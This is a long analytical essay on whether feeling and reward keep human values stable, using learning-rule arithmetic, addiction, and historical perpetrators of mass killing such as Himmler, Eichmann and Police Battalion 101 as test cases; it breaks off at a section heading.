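# Ideology, Addiction and Conversion: When Feeling and Reward Fail to Hold Human Values in Place

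## The claim that feeling and reward keep human values stable

One explanation for why people's values change slowly is that feelings keep them stable. Pain, pleasure, pity and attachment persist whatever a person comes to believe, and they keep drawing the person back to the same concerns. For example, a woman who gives up her religion and concludes that human beings are only arrangements of atoms still feels pain when she burns herself and distress when she hears a child crying.

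The response to crying is at least widespread. *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry* reports on the behaviour of 684 new mothers in 11 countries. It also reports brain scans of 43 first-time American mothers listening to their own infants, 44 experienced Chinese mothers, and 12 Italian women, some of them mothers. It identifies a specific set of behaviours, with corresponding brain regions, as the primary human response to an infant's distress. Women without children showed different brain responses, so experience also plays a part. This is indirect evidence for the claim, because mothers in 11 countries presumably hold quite different beliefs yet respond in similar ways. A direct test would follow the same people through a change of belief.

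A new theory might leave feelings alone because, according to the essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the brain runs two kinds of learning side by side. One updates a person's picture of the world based on what they see and hear, and the other updates what they want based on how things turn out for them. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda improves someone's picture of the world without changing their desires, whereas trying a new activity and finding it delightful gives them a new desire.

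New beliefs can also damage values in a different way, by removing what a person valued from their picture of the world. *Ontological crisis*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives loss of faith as the clear human case. Motives that made sense in a world with God become obsolete, perhaps even nonsensical, and the former believer has to rebuild their preferences. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines the same problem in an artificial agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms, but when it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer refers to anything definite. A goal about the agent's own sensations would survive the change. De Blanc remarked that humans and other animals rely only partly on learning based on such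 goals. The claim that feeling and reward keep human values stable concerns how much of human valuing works this way.

People also use the claim in debates about AI. *If and how humans are stably aligned* raises the worry that a mind's values could drift over years of learning, while *Will AI be able to rethink its goals* argues that intelligence and new information can change what a mind finds rewarding.

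### Feelings, reward signals and endorsed values

*Affect* means pleasant or unpleasant feelings, such as pain, disgust, pity, fear and affection. In *On Valence*, the philosopher Carruthers also includes tiredness and bodily discomfort, and reports a growing view that pleasantness and unpleasantness are the common currency of all intuitive decisions. A *reward signal* is the brain's signal that something went better or worse than expected. It changes what the person seeks later, even if they don't feel it. An *affective anchor* is any feeling or reward signal that, according to the claim, keeps a person's values from changing much.

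An *endorsed value* is something a person, on reflection, considers worth pursuing or protecting. It can differ from what they crave and from what they do. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's standard example of a drug addict who may desire the drug while also desiring not to desire it. *Value drift* is a lasting change in endorsed values, so temporary cravings and forced obedience do not count.

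Many psychologists treat feeling as part of what a value is, so these definitions deliberately keep the two apart. Schwartz (2022), whose theory of basic values is among the most widely used, says the first feature of values is that they are "beliefs linked inextricably to affect". Sotala goes further and proposes that a value is a concept covering situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the brain stores the concept's worth as the good or bad feeling attached to it. If feeling is part of the definition of a value, the claim that feeling and reward keep values stable is partly true by definition, because a conviction that had lost all its feeling would no longer count as a value. The people who matter here are those who act against their own higher-order desires, and Sotala concedes that his definition does not fully explain them.

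Conduct is no more reliable as a measure of values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about far more than their actions can demonstrate. For example, obeying an order doesn't show that someone values what they were told to do.

### How a displaced estimate returns

The best-developed mechanism behind the claim comes from the study of animal learning. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace it to Edward Thorndike, who observed that cats repeat actions that turn out pleasantly and drop those that do not. Leon Kamin later found that mere pairing is not enough. Once rats had thoroughly learned that one cue predicts an outcome, he added a second cue, and the rats learned nothing about it. The outcome no longer surprised them. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this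 into a formula in 1972, and a simple version, as in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, runs:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the gap between what the person received and what they expected, and it corresponds to the reward signal. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap that one experience closes.

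Suppose a man has long enjoyed evenings with an old friend, and that each evening is worth 10 to him on some arbitrary scale. He joins a group whose members persuade him that outsiders will only drain him, and his estimate of such an evening drops to 2. He goes anyway, out of habit, and the evenings are as good as ever. With α at 0.5:

| Evening | He expects | He receives | Gap | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
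| 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9.5 |

Each evening multiplies the remaining distance by (1 − α), so after *n* evenings the distance is (1 − α)ⁿ times its starting value. At a learning rate of 0.5, the distance falls from 8 to 0.5 in four evenings, and at a rate of 0.1 this takes 27 evenings. As long as the man keeps going and the evenings stay good, his estimate climbs back without anyone having to argue with him.

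Both conditions are easy to break. If he stops seeing the friend, he gets no new reward to learn from, and the estimate stays at 2 indefinitely. People sometimes prevent such learning deliberately. *Perils* gives the example of its author, who avoids cigarettes so as never to start wanting them. And if the group's suspicion sours the friendship, so that each evening is now worth only 3, the same arithmetic lowers an estimate of 10 to 6.5, then 4.75, then about 3.9. The rule moves his estimate toward whatever reward he now receives, even when that takes it away from his old values.

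There is good evidence that brains do something like this. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that many dopamine neurons in monkeys fired more at an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not change their firing at a fully expected reward. Dudhabhate and Costa note that 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons recorded in those experiments fitted this pattern. Later researchers used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in rats, and the rats learned about a cue that Kamin's effect would otherwise have blocked, which shows that the signal is a cause of learning.

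The simple formula does not cover everything. Dopamine also supports learning when there is no reward, and *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* notes recordings suggesting that part of the supposed learning signal may reflect the ongoing regulation of behaviour. Two findings bear on stability because they show that the value of a reward can change suddenly, without many small corrections. When experimenters make a particular reward less valuable, the dopamine response to it falls immediately, without repeated disappointments. Sotala recounts that rats that normally dislike intensely salty tastes begin to want salt once their bodies lack it, before they have tasted it in that state.

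A longer version of the rule adds the estimated worth of whatever comes next. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates it with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. The cheese is worth 1 and the mouse expected 0, so the difference passes back to the sound, which now has worth of its own. A twenty-dollar bill acquires its appeal in the same way. Much of what people care about, such as a flag, a career or a creed, is more like the bill than the cheese. A burn hurts without any teaching, but the appeal of a flag depends on a chain of associations that can change.

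The formula tracks how much reward a situation brings, but it does not yet account for endorsed values, because a person can know that something is rewarding and still think it worthless. De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward is evidence about what is worth having. He compares it to the image on the retina, from which people judge an object's distance even though distance is not a property of the image. People can discount reward they know to be misleading, much as they discount an optical illusion. They can also revise an estimate by thought alone, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

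His proposal explains how an addict can disown a craving by dismissing it as misleading evidence. A person can dismiss pity in the same way if a doctrine has taught them to regard it as weakness.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that feeling keeps values stable may mean quite different things, and evidence that refutes one of these claims may have no bearing on another.

The *fixing claim*, the strongest, is that feeling and reward determine what a person values, and beliefs settle only how to get it. On this view, people care most deeply about things like whether they feel loved or despised, safe or threatened, and most upheavals of belief don't change those concerns. The weaker *cost claim* is that people can abandon a value that strong feelings support, but doing so causes distress and takes effort, and they tend to return to the value when the pressure to abandon it lifts.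 The *input claim* is that feeling is one consideration among several, and a sufficiently firm belief can permanently outweigh it.

| | Fixing claim | Cost claim | Input claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrocity | Only people who lack the usual revulsion, or have lost it, come to endorse the killing | Many comply, but with distress and with aids that weaken the feeling; most later return to their old values | People who think the killing right carry on despite full revulsion, and still defend it years later |
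| Addiction | Whoever receives enough reward from a drug comes to endorse taking it | Users go on disowning the drug, and stop more often when stopping gets easier | Reasons can defeat a craving that has not weakened |
| Conversion | Professed beliefs change; values hardly move | Values move slowly, and least where feeling is strongest | Values follow the new doctrine and stay there, even while feelings lag behind |

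Addiction is a problem for the claim that feeling and reward keep human values stable. If reward determines values, then a drug that delivers enormous reward should determine them too. Defenders who want to say that an addict's real values persist during addiction therefore have to say which rewards count, and that requires a standard other than reward.

One argument for the claim comes from history. In a discussion under *Which values are stable under ontology*, the commenter Thane Ruthenis observed that people did not stop valuing people when they learned that people are collections of atoms and not immortal souls. They described what they valued in new terms. He compared losing God to a child coming home to find that his mother had no time to bake the cake she promised. The world contains less of what the child values, but his values have not changed. Another commenter replied that medieval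 believers were never persuaded of anything, but were replaced by a later population with a different concept of "human". This commenter added that a believer who does lose faith becomes a different agent, whom the earlier one would not accept as an heir.

The reply about populations is good, because the fact that a society went on caring about people through the scientific revolution is little evidence of what happens inside one person who changes their mind. The point about heirs is weaker. As Ruthenis noted, religions have reason to teach their followers that losing faith is a kind of death, so what a believer says beforehand about losing faith is poor evidence of what will happen.

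Whether feeling and reward keep a value stable may depend largely on the value. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) suggests dividing human values into those that rest on reward systems common to all mammals (fear, rage, care, grief and a few others), specifically human elaborations such as belonging to a group, and the products of several thousand years of deliberation and culture. The claim that feeling and reward provide stability is fairly plausible for the care of infants, but much less so for the separation of church and state, which no mammalian feeling obviously supports.

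Culture may also shape the feelings themselves. Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who suggested that children start out able to develop many moral intuitions and gradually lose those that their culture neglects, much as they lose the ability to hear speech sounds that their language does not use. Haidt also thought there might be evidence that immersion in a culture between the ages of about 9 and 15 fixes its norms permanently. If Haidt is right, feelings do keep values stable, but the values they stabilize differ between cultures. For example, a child who grows up in a warrior society would have feelings that keep a warrior's values stable.

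### Four ways an anchor can fail

A feeling that should restrain someone can fail to do so in several ways, and nearly all of them have mild everyday examples.

A parent who holds a screaming toddler still for a vaccination feels the full force of their own distress but acts against it, so the feeling is *overruled*. This is consistent with the learning rule, which describes what a person expects an experience to be like and leaves open what else goes into the decision. The parent's endorsed value is the child's health, and overruling the distress serves it. An overruled feeling is therefore not in itself a sign that a person's values have changed. Someone who commits a crime under threat also overrules a feeling, with no change in what they endorse.

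A medical student who felt sick at the first dissection and feels nothing at the twentieth has a *dulled* feeling. Orders, distance and repetition can all weaken a response, though they may do so in different ways. *Perils* hypothesizes that compassion is shaped by learning when other people are physically present, and that it is not unlearned in their absence because the brain in effect sets the learning rate to zero. If so, killing from far away would fail to trigger a person's compassion but would not teach them to stop caring, and a face-to-face meeting should bring the compassion back. Dulling by repetition at close quarters would be harder to reverse.

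A *redirected* feeling keeps its strength but changes its object. Affection, loyalty and the fear of rejection can pass from a family to a regiment, a congregation or a leader. The learning rule then works just as efficiently for the new object. This case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that strong feeling is a safeguard, because the more strongly a person attaches, the more firmly the new attachment will hold.

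A *corrupted* signal is a reward signal produced by a drug instead of by the good it normally tracks. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* describes a leading hypothesis that addictive drugs drive dopamine release directly. De Font-Reaulx illustrates the general problem with food. If healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar, no amount of further learning will correct the estimate, and the learner will settle confidently on sweets.

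We cannot tell what happened to a person's values from what happened to the feeling alone, so each case needs two further tests.

One question is whether people's endorsed values changed. Evidence includes what they say when they can speak without penalty, whether they try to stop, and what they would want for their own children. Ideally, researchers would have measurements of these values from before and after. Testimony given afterwards is suspect because a defendant has reason to say he hated what he did, and a loyal veteran has reason to say the opposite.

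The other question is whether the old values returned once the pressure ended. Sotala distinguishes values that a person holds only because they lead to some reward, which lose their appeal when that connection breaks, from values that persist after the original source of reward has gone. *Value Internalization* (2024) starts from the example of children, who learn a great deal from their caregivers' approval and still care about what they learned when the adult leaves the room. A new recruit's values could be of either sort. They depended on his comrades' approval if they fade when the group disperses, and they have become his own if they last through twenty years of solitude.

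A failure to return is ambiguous, however. The man in the worked example recovers his estimate only by spending evenings with his friend. A former member who never again meets the people the group taught him to despise will keep his low opinion of them, and an observer could mistake the effect of this lack of contact for a deep conversion. A return can also mislead if the person has merely come under new pressure from a court or a worried family.

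### The people who did not change

Most of the cases that test the claim are famous because feeling and reward appear to have failed to keep a person's values stable, so they are a poor guide to how often such failures happen.

Suppose a movement tells 1,000 people to cut off their parents. Thirty do it, and 970 refuse or drift away. Journalists write about the thirty. Someone who reads only those stories sees attachment fail every time and concludes that family feeling is weak, even though family feeling, or something else, kept 970 people from complying. The thirty stories might have read the same if 900 people had complied.

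Even the figure of 3 per cent needs a comparison, because some people break with their parents without help from any movement. If 20 in every 1,000 similar people do so over the same period, the movement accounts for perhaps 10 of the 30. The 1,000 may also have differed from other people before they joined, since people who are already estranged from their families have more reason to attend the first meeting.

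Explanations have the same problem. Suppose an investigator interviews the thirty who joined and learns that 27 of them were lonely at the time. This alone doesn't show that loneliness made their values less stable, because 873 of the 970 who refused may have been lonely too. The proportion would then be 90 per cent in both groups, and loneliness would not help predict who would join.

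## Killers who felt revulsion and carried on

Some people who take part in mass killing shake, retch or vomit as they do it, and then go on killing. They are a problem for the fixing claim, which implies that only someone who lacks the usual revulsion, or has lost it, could come to endorse the killing. A man who is sick at the sight of his victims and still believes he is doing right would be a counterexample. An observer may be unable to tell him from a man who is just as sick but privately thinks the killing wrong, and who is not a counterexample because he has acted against his values without changing them.

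### Bennett's three consciences

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974) described how feelings and principles can conflict. He used "sympathy" to mean every kind of fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness or reluctance to do something that will hurt them. He defined a morality as a set of principles that a person sincerely accepts and tries to live by, and called a morality bad if he himself deeply disapproved of its principles. Under these definitions, a murderer can be conscientious and may struggle as much as anyone else to live up to his principles.

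His first case is Mark Twain's Huck Finn, a white boy from Missouri. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck begins to feel guilty for helping to rob Miss Watson, who owns Jim and never did Huck any harm. When Jim adds that he will steal his children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck decides to turn him in and at once feels "light as a feather". He sets off in a canoe to do it. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting for runaways then ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He concludes that he is too weak to do right.

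Bennett pointed out that Huck has several arguments for giving Jim up and none for protecting him, only a feeling that takes away his resolve.

Bennett's example of the opposite outcome was Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Himmler believed he had a duty to destroy the Jews and carried it out, though he told his physician, Felix Kersten, that it would be a great burden. He boasted that his men had kept to a narrow path between becoming "heartless ruffians" and having nervous breakdowns. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten attributed to a conflict that ran through Himmler's whole life.

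Bennett's third example is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century Calvinist theologian in New England, who seems to have felt no conflict. Edwards taught that a crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad, so eternal torment is exactly the right punishment. He said the saved would rejoice as they watched the damned suffer, and would feel no pity because they would know that God felt none. Bennett thought this morality worse than Himmler's and suspected that ordinary sympathy played little part in Edwards's life. But Edwards never had to watch anyone burn, and his sermons are weak evidence of what he would have felt if he had.

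After lying to the slave hunters, Huck decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever is easiest at the time. Bennett thought this was a mistake, even for someone as kind as Huck, because principles help people behave well when they are angry, depressed or mean and their sympathy has temporarily failed. He also thought people should use sympathy to test their principles, since someone who sees what a principle leads to may no longer be able to hold it. His example was Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist, although Bennett admitted that he couldn't document the change in detail.

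Bennett did not think sympathy should always win. He thought the Allies were right to fight the Second World War, and that a soldier horrified by particular incidents would have been right not to let that horror make him a pacifist. But Himmler could have said much the same about his own men. Bennett recognized that nobody can coherently call the morality they accept a bad one, so he advised people to keep their sympathies sharp and their principles open to revision. This is sensible advice, but it gives a person no way of knowing, in the moment, whether their sympathies or their principles have gone wrong.

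Of these four people, only Owen changed an endorsed value because of what he felt. Huck's feeling changed what he did, but he still believed slavery was right. Himmler's feeling, if he had it, changed neither his conduct nor his principles.

### Whether Huck acts on feeling alone

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Bennett underrated Huck. On her view, which Clarke (2020) sets out in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Huck keeps noticing things during the journey that show Jim is a person like himself. He never thinks them through, but they are why he can't hand Jim over, so he acts for a good moral reason that he could not state. Arpaly contrasts him with Ron, a Jewish extremist who would like to kill a woman named Tamara and refrains only because she is Jewish. Ron does the right thing, but his reason has nothing to do with what makes killing wrong.

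If Arpaly is right, Huck has two conflicting values and acts on the one he doesn't know he has, so he is no longer an example of a bare feeling defeating a value. Peter Coveney, who edited the novel for Penguin, similarly thought Huck was torn between two moralities.

Clarke rejects both readings because of how the novel ends. Huck and Tom Sawyer find Jim locked in a cabin and could easily free him, but Tom wants an adventure and they drag the escape out for three weeks. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. Huck remarks with satisfaction on how well the candlestick worked. He would hardly treat a friend this way if he had recognized him as an equal. Clarke suggests that when Huck met the slave hunters he had grasped only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than most slaves. Later Huck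 decides that Jim is "white inside", which lets him make an exception for Jim without changing his beliefs about anyone else.

Clarke's other objection is a stronger challenge to Bennett's conclusion. When Jim talks about stealing his children, Huck feels sorry for their owner, whom he has never met, and feels nothing for the children. Huck's sympathy already follows the morality of a slave-owning society, so he can't use it as an independent check on that morality.

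Huck is also fictional, so he can show at most that such a mind is believable. Himmler was real, but his motives are disputed too. In *Moral Delusion*, a reply to Bennett, Beehler (1981) cited passages in Kersten's memoirs where Himmler answers pleas on behalf of the Jews by saying that Hitler would have him hanged. If Himmler carried on out of fear, he is not an example of principle defeating sympathy. The remark about the great burden also comes from Kersten, so anyone who relies on it has to explain the remarks about hanging as well.

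### How pity became a burden to be proud of

Himmler's speech to SS generals at Posen, in occupied Poland, on 4 October 1943 is better evidence of how he wanted his men to understand their feelings. A recording survives, and American prosecutors published parts of the text in English in *Nazi Conspiracy and Aggression* (1946), as *Partial Translation of Document 1919-PS*.

Himmler spoke openly of "the extermination of the Jewish race". He complained that Germans who approved of it each knew one decent Jew who ought to be spared. He said that none of these people had seen it done, but that most of his listeners knew what it meant to see 100, 500 or 1,000 corpses lying side by side. In his view, having "stuck it out" and remained decent had made them hard, and he called this a page of glory that nobody would ever write. He also recalled the night in 1934 when the SS shot its own comrades. It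 had appalled everyone, he said, but each man was certain he would do it again if ordered.

Elsewhere in the speech, Himmler showed them how to answer pity. If a man objected that he couldn't make women and children dig an anti-tank ditch because the work would kill them, Himmler's reply was "You are a murderer of your own blood", since German soldiers, the sons of German mothers, would die without the ditch. He was asking the man to transfer his pity from the people in front of him to people he could not see. He also said that an officer who felt unable to answer for an order should ask honestly to be excused. His superior might then decide that he had lost his nerve and retire him on a pension. Refusing could therefore give these senior men a reputation for weakness.

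Bennett's reading of "decent", that the men had kept their human sympathies, is doubtful. Earlier in the speech Himmler said that an SS man must be honest, decent, loyal and comradely to people of his own blood "and to nobody else". Shortly after the passage about corpses, he threatened death to any SS man who took so much as a mark of the victims' property, so by "decent" he may simply have meant that the men didn't steal. The speech is good evidence that Himmler expected killing to distress his men, but weaker evidence that their distress was compassion.

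Hannah Arendt, who reported on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, explained how this kind of talk could work. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* she wrote that the killers were not sadists by nature, and that the authorities tried to weed out men who enjoyed the work. Those who remained still felt the "animal pity" that affects normal people when they see physical suffering. Himmler's solution, according to Arendt, was to make them pity themselves. Instead of dwelling on the horrible things he was doing to others, a man could dwell on the horrible sights he had to endure and how heavily his duty weighed on him. His pity was as strong as before, but in the terms used earlier, it had been redirected as well as overruled.

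A man sees the victims and feels sick. His leaders have already taught him that giving in to this feeling is weakness and that carrying on despite it is a sacrifice. He stays, and then takes pride in how much revulsion he overcame.

The warning matters because it can stop him from treating his nausea as evidence that the killing is wrong. Suppose he is 80 per cent sure that the killing is right, and thinks a wrongful killing would sicken him nine times in ten and a rightful one only three times in ten. If he is sick, his confidence should fall to about 57 per cent. But if his commander has persuaded him that even a rightful killing sickens a decent man nine times in ten, he learns nothing from equally strong nausea and remains 80 per cent sure. This fits De Font-Reaulx's comparison of reward to evidence, since people can discount evidence that they have learned to expect whatever the truth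 is.

Eichmann came to treat mercy as a lapse. He admitted in Jerusalem that he had made two exceptions, for a half-Jewish cousin and for a Jewish couple in Vienna whom his uncle had asked him to help. He was still uncomfortable about this inconsistency, and said he had "confessed his sins" to his superiors. Arendt thought he took his refusal to make other exceptions as proof that he had done his duty against his inclinations. She wrote that many Germans must have been tempted not to murder, and had learned to resist the temptation. Eichmann may have felt less of this temptation than he let her believe. The philosopher Ditte Marie Munch-Jurisic (2022) notes in *Perpetrator Disgust* that later studies found him to be much more antisemitic than Arendt presumed, and to have had more executive responsibility.

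A smaller case shows that affection can survive without protecting anybody. The historian Claudia Koonz (2003), in *The Nazi Conscience*, describes an ethic under which Germans owed fair treatment only to members of their own ethnic community. Alfons Heck belonged to the Hitler Youth in 1940, when the Gestapo took away all the Jews in his village, including his best friend, Heinz. Heck thought, "What a misfortune Heinz is Jewish," not that it was terrible to arrest Jews. As an adult, he said that he had accepted deportation as just, and his account is more believable than most because it does him no credit. He was sorry to lose his friend, but he saw the loss as bad luck, so it gave him no reason to doubt the policy.

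### Erdemović and Congo

Munch-Jurisic uses "perpetrator disgust" as a loose name for the bodily distress that some killers show, including dizziness, crying, trembling, vomiting and fainting. The distress can come during the killing, soon afterwards, or many years later when the killer talks about it.

In July 1995 Dražen Erdemović, a low-ranking Bosnian Serb soldier, stood in a firing squad outside Srebrenica while Bosniak men and boys lined up with their backs to the guns. He began to feel ill but kept shooting, and hundreds of people were killed that afternoon. Later he ran into the bushes and vomited a yellowish liquid that smelled of alcohol. Erdemović pleaded guilty before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and said that he would have been killed if he had refused. If that is true, we cannot tell from his conduct whether his values had changed. His sickness is also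 hard to interpret, because the alcohol could have caused some of it, and he could have been drinking to get through the day.

Anwar Congo killed alleged communists in Indonesia during the purges of the 1960s. In Joshua Oppenheimer's documentary *The Act of Killing* (2012), he takes the film crew to a rooftop in Medan where he used to kill people. As he describes the murders, he begins to convulse. He recovers enough to explain that he strangled his victims with wire because it was less bloody, then convulses again and has to sit down. He spits but doesn't vomit. Many commentators took this as a sign of remorse. Munch-Jurisic is more cautious, and finds a striking lack of contrition in Oppenheimer's films about the Indonesian killers, who live in a country that never punished them.

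She argues that distress of this kind rarely leads perpetrators to act better. They mainly look for ways to overcome their own discomfort, and the most common result is more violence. In a 2023 summary of the book, she adds that most soldiers get over the initial shock of killing, even those who feel explicit compunction, and that few refuse or protest.

She argues that a man in a killing unit has little chance to interpret his distress as a reason to stop. The people around him treat the killing as necessary, so he sees the distress as a weakness of his own. He can relieve it by leaving, which may have serious consequences for him, or by making the killing easier on himself, perhaps by drinking or persuading himself that the victims deserve it. The organizations she describes help with this by providing alcohol, parties and extra money, and sometimes by assuring men that their sickness proves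 they are still moral. All of these leave him better able to kill the next day. Congo's wire fits the pattern, because he found the blood unpleasant and the wire let him kill without spilling it.

### Whether revulsion shows a natural aversion to killing

Other scholars interpret the sickness more hopefully. The philosopher Jonathan Glover described Himmler's reported nausea at a mass shooting as a "breakthrough of the human responses". The historian Christopher Browning, who studied Police Battalion 101, a German unit that shot Jews in Poland, saw such breakdowns as a sign of some basic human instinct. Munch-Jurisic calls this the moral view. In one version, people are born with an aversion to killing, and in another they acquire it from their upbringing. In both versions, the distress could lead to something better.

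Sceptics reply that the revulsion is merely aesthetic. Blood and brain matter are disgusting whether or not anyone has done wrong, and a person might react the same way to an accident. Munch-Jurisic thinks this is sometimes true but can't explain the killers who also express guilt. She argues that disgust signals that a person has breached a value they once absorbed, which may be good or bad, and which they may no longer believe in. She told the historian Waitman Beorn, in *Nazi Perpetrators and Disgust with Ditte Marie Munch-Jurisic*, that she began her research expecting to find a moral instinct. She also described men who told her after lectures that they still feel some revulsion at the thought of gay sex, though they completely reject homophobia. Their disgust comes from values they have given up, so it would be a mistake to treat it as their real moral opinion.

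This is a good argument against trusting disgust as a guide to right and wrong. It is weaker evidence that people have no natural aversion to killing, because an aversion could be innate and almost universal but still too weak to outweigh a commander, a frightened peer group and a doctrine. Vomiting doesn't prove that the aversion is innate either, because nearly all cultures teach children not to kill members of their own community, and a learned prohibition could produce the same symptoms.

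Her claim that distress usually leads to more violence also goes further than case histories can support. Most of her cases come from Nazi Germany and other organizations that were exceptionally good at making people kill. A man who felt sick before the first shot and got himself transferred probably wouldn't appear among them. A proper test would compare the men in a single unit who fell ill with those who didn't, and count how many in each group stopped killing.

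Her own book contains at least one exception. An officer who worked on death row had a strong physical reaction to one execution, and after a long period of uncertainty he changed his mind about the death penalty. The reaction started the change, but he also had to think about what it meant. Owen also spent time turning his experience into an argument. A man in a firing squad has little time to think, because he has to shoot again within minutes, and the people around him have already told him what his nausea means.

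### The reliability of perpetrators' testimony

Nearly all of this evidence depends on what killers said they felt. Most of their testimony comes from courtrooms or from interviews many years later, and in both settings a man has reason to say he was horrified, because it makes him seem more humane and may make a judge more lenient. He may also believe it, since people often misidentify the cause of their own feelings, and decades of retelling make this worse.

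The most famous story of perpetrator disgust is about Himmler's visit to a mass shooting of Jews near Minsk. Karl Wolff, an SS general, described the visit at least twice, and Munch-Jurisic compares his accounts.

| | Account published around the time of Eichmann's trial | Account given for the television series *The World at War* |
|---|---|---|
| Himmler's reaction | Staggers, turns green and vomits after brain matter splashes him | Turns green, sways and almost faints, but does not vomit |
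| Wolff's role | Himmler forces him to watch | Already experienced, he tries to talk Himmler out of watching |

Wolff claimed that Himmler was there by chance. The historian Peter Padfield showed that Himmler had planned to inspect the shootings, and suspected that Wolff made up the vomiting. Witnesses at Wolff's own trial said that Himmler stayed for another round of killing and then gave a speech about the sacred necessity of the task, which strengthened the men's resolve. Yet genocide scholars often repeat Wolff's story as fact. Some add that Himmler's discomfort led him to order a more "humane" method of killing, which led to the gas chambers. If that were true, it would support Munch-Jurisic's view of what distress does, but it depends on Wolff's doubtful testimony.

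Congo's convulsions are better attested, because they are on film. But he knew he was being filmed, and a reaction more than forty years later is poor evidence of how he felt at the time. Himmler gave the Posen speech to fellow perpetrators while the killing was still going on, and he had no court to impress. He acknowledged that the work was terrible and in the same speech claimed "the moral right" to do it. If Himmler meant what he said, this counts against the fixing claim even without Wolff's account. The speech doesn't show what his listeners believed, since a general who sat through it in silence may not have agreed with it.

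Eichmann also claimed, before his capture and trial, that he had felt revulsion. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *Excerpts from the Sassen Papers*, taken from interviews he gave in Argentina, he recalls first seeing a mobile gas van. A doctor invited him to look through a peephole at the people inside, but he refused, his knees buckling. He told his superior in Berlin, Heinrich Müller, that things should not be done this way, and Müller reproached him for not timing the procedure with a stopwatch. Eichmann went on organizing deportations for years.

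Professing revulsion could help a loyal Nazi as well as a defendant, so this account isn't necessarily reliable just because Eichmann had no judge to persuade. A man who still believed in the cause could offer his buckling knees as proof of how much he had given for it, just as a defendant could offer them as proof that he had never really agreed with the killing.

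## How killing became easier, and what it left behind

A man who vomits at his first shooting may feel very little at his tenth. Psychologists call this weakening of a response with repetition *habituation*. Distance can also dull the feeling, but that effect should disappear the next time he has to kill at close range.

Historians can follow both processes in Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men that served in occupied Poland. Investigators in Hamburg questioned 210 of its former members in the 1960s and early 1970s. Browning's *One Day in Jozefow* uses their testimony to reconstruct the battalion's first massacre.

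### The offer at Józefów

Little about these men suggested that they would become mass killers. Their average age was 39, and the army considered them too old for the front. Most came from Hamburg, one of the least Nazi cities in Germany. More than 60 per cent were working-class, typically dock workers or truck drivers, and about 35 per cent were lower-middle-class, mostly salesmen and clerks. About a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the Nazi Party. They had all grown up before Hitler took power, so they had known other moral standards.

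On 13 July 1942 the battalion arrived at dawn in Józefów, a village with about 1,800 Jewish inhabitants. The battalion's commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was a 53-year-old career policeman whom the men called "Papa Trapp". He had tears in his eyes as he explained their orders. They were to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot the rest of the village's Jews, about 1,500 women, children and old people. He said that he disliked the orders too, and that remembering the bombs falling on women and children in Germany might help them. Then he said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out.

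One man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve more men then came forward and handed in their rifles.

Others got out of the shooting later in the day. Several men asked the captain of First Company for a different assignment and he refused, but those who asked the first sergeant got guard duty. In Second Company, some men stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. Many who began shooting soon stopped. One man shot an old woman and could not go on. Another asked to leave when he found that his next victims were a mother and daughter from Kassel, in Germany. A third lasted until his fourth victim, then ran into the forest and vomited.

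Browning later estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the men in the firing squads quit at some point, most of them very early (cited in Navarick, 2012, *Historical Psychology and the Milgram Paradigm*). The rest kept shooting until dusk. Each walked into the forest beside the person he was about to shoot, then fired into that person's neck or head at point-blank range. That night they ate almost nothing and drank heavily, and one of them woke from a nightmare firing his gun into the ceiling.

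The consequences of refusing were fairly mild. A reserve lieutenant who owned a lumber business had told his superiors the evening before that he could not take part. Trapp gave him other duties and protected him, and the lieutenant eventually went home to Hamburg, where he was promoted. Ordinary policemen who refused had to do extra guard duty and put up with contempt. One said that the officers wanted only "men" on their killing expeditions and considered him "no man".

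Navarick, a psychologist, thinks the testimony shows that the men who quit felt no more revulsion than the men who stayed, because those who finished the job seemed just as distressed. Some of those who refused explained that they had a trade or a business waiting at home, so it didn't matter if their police careers suffered. The lieutenant also said that he had known many Jews through his work, which no one else mentioned. Among those who stayed, one man admitted that he had been a coward, and another said he had not wanted his comrades to think he was a coward.

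### Why nobody asked to stop at Łomazy

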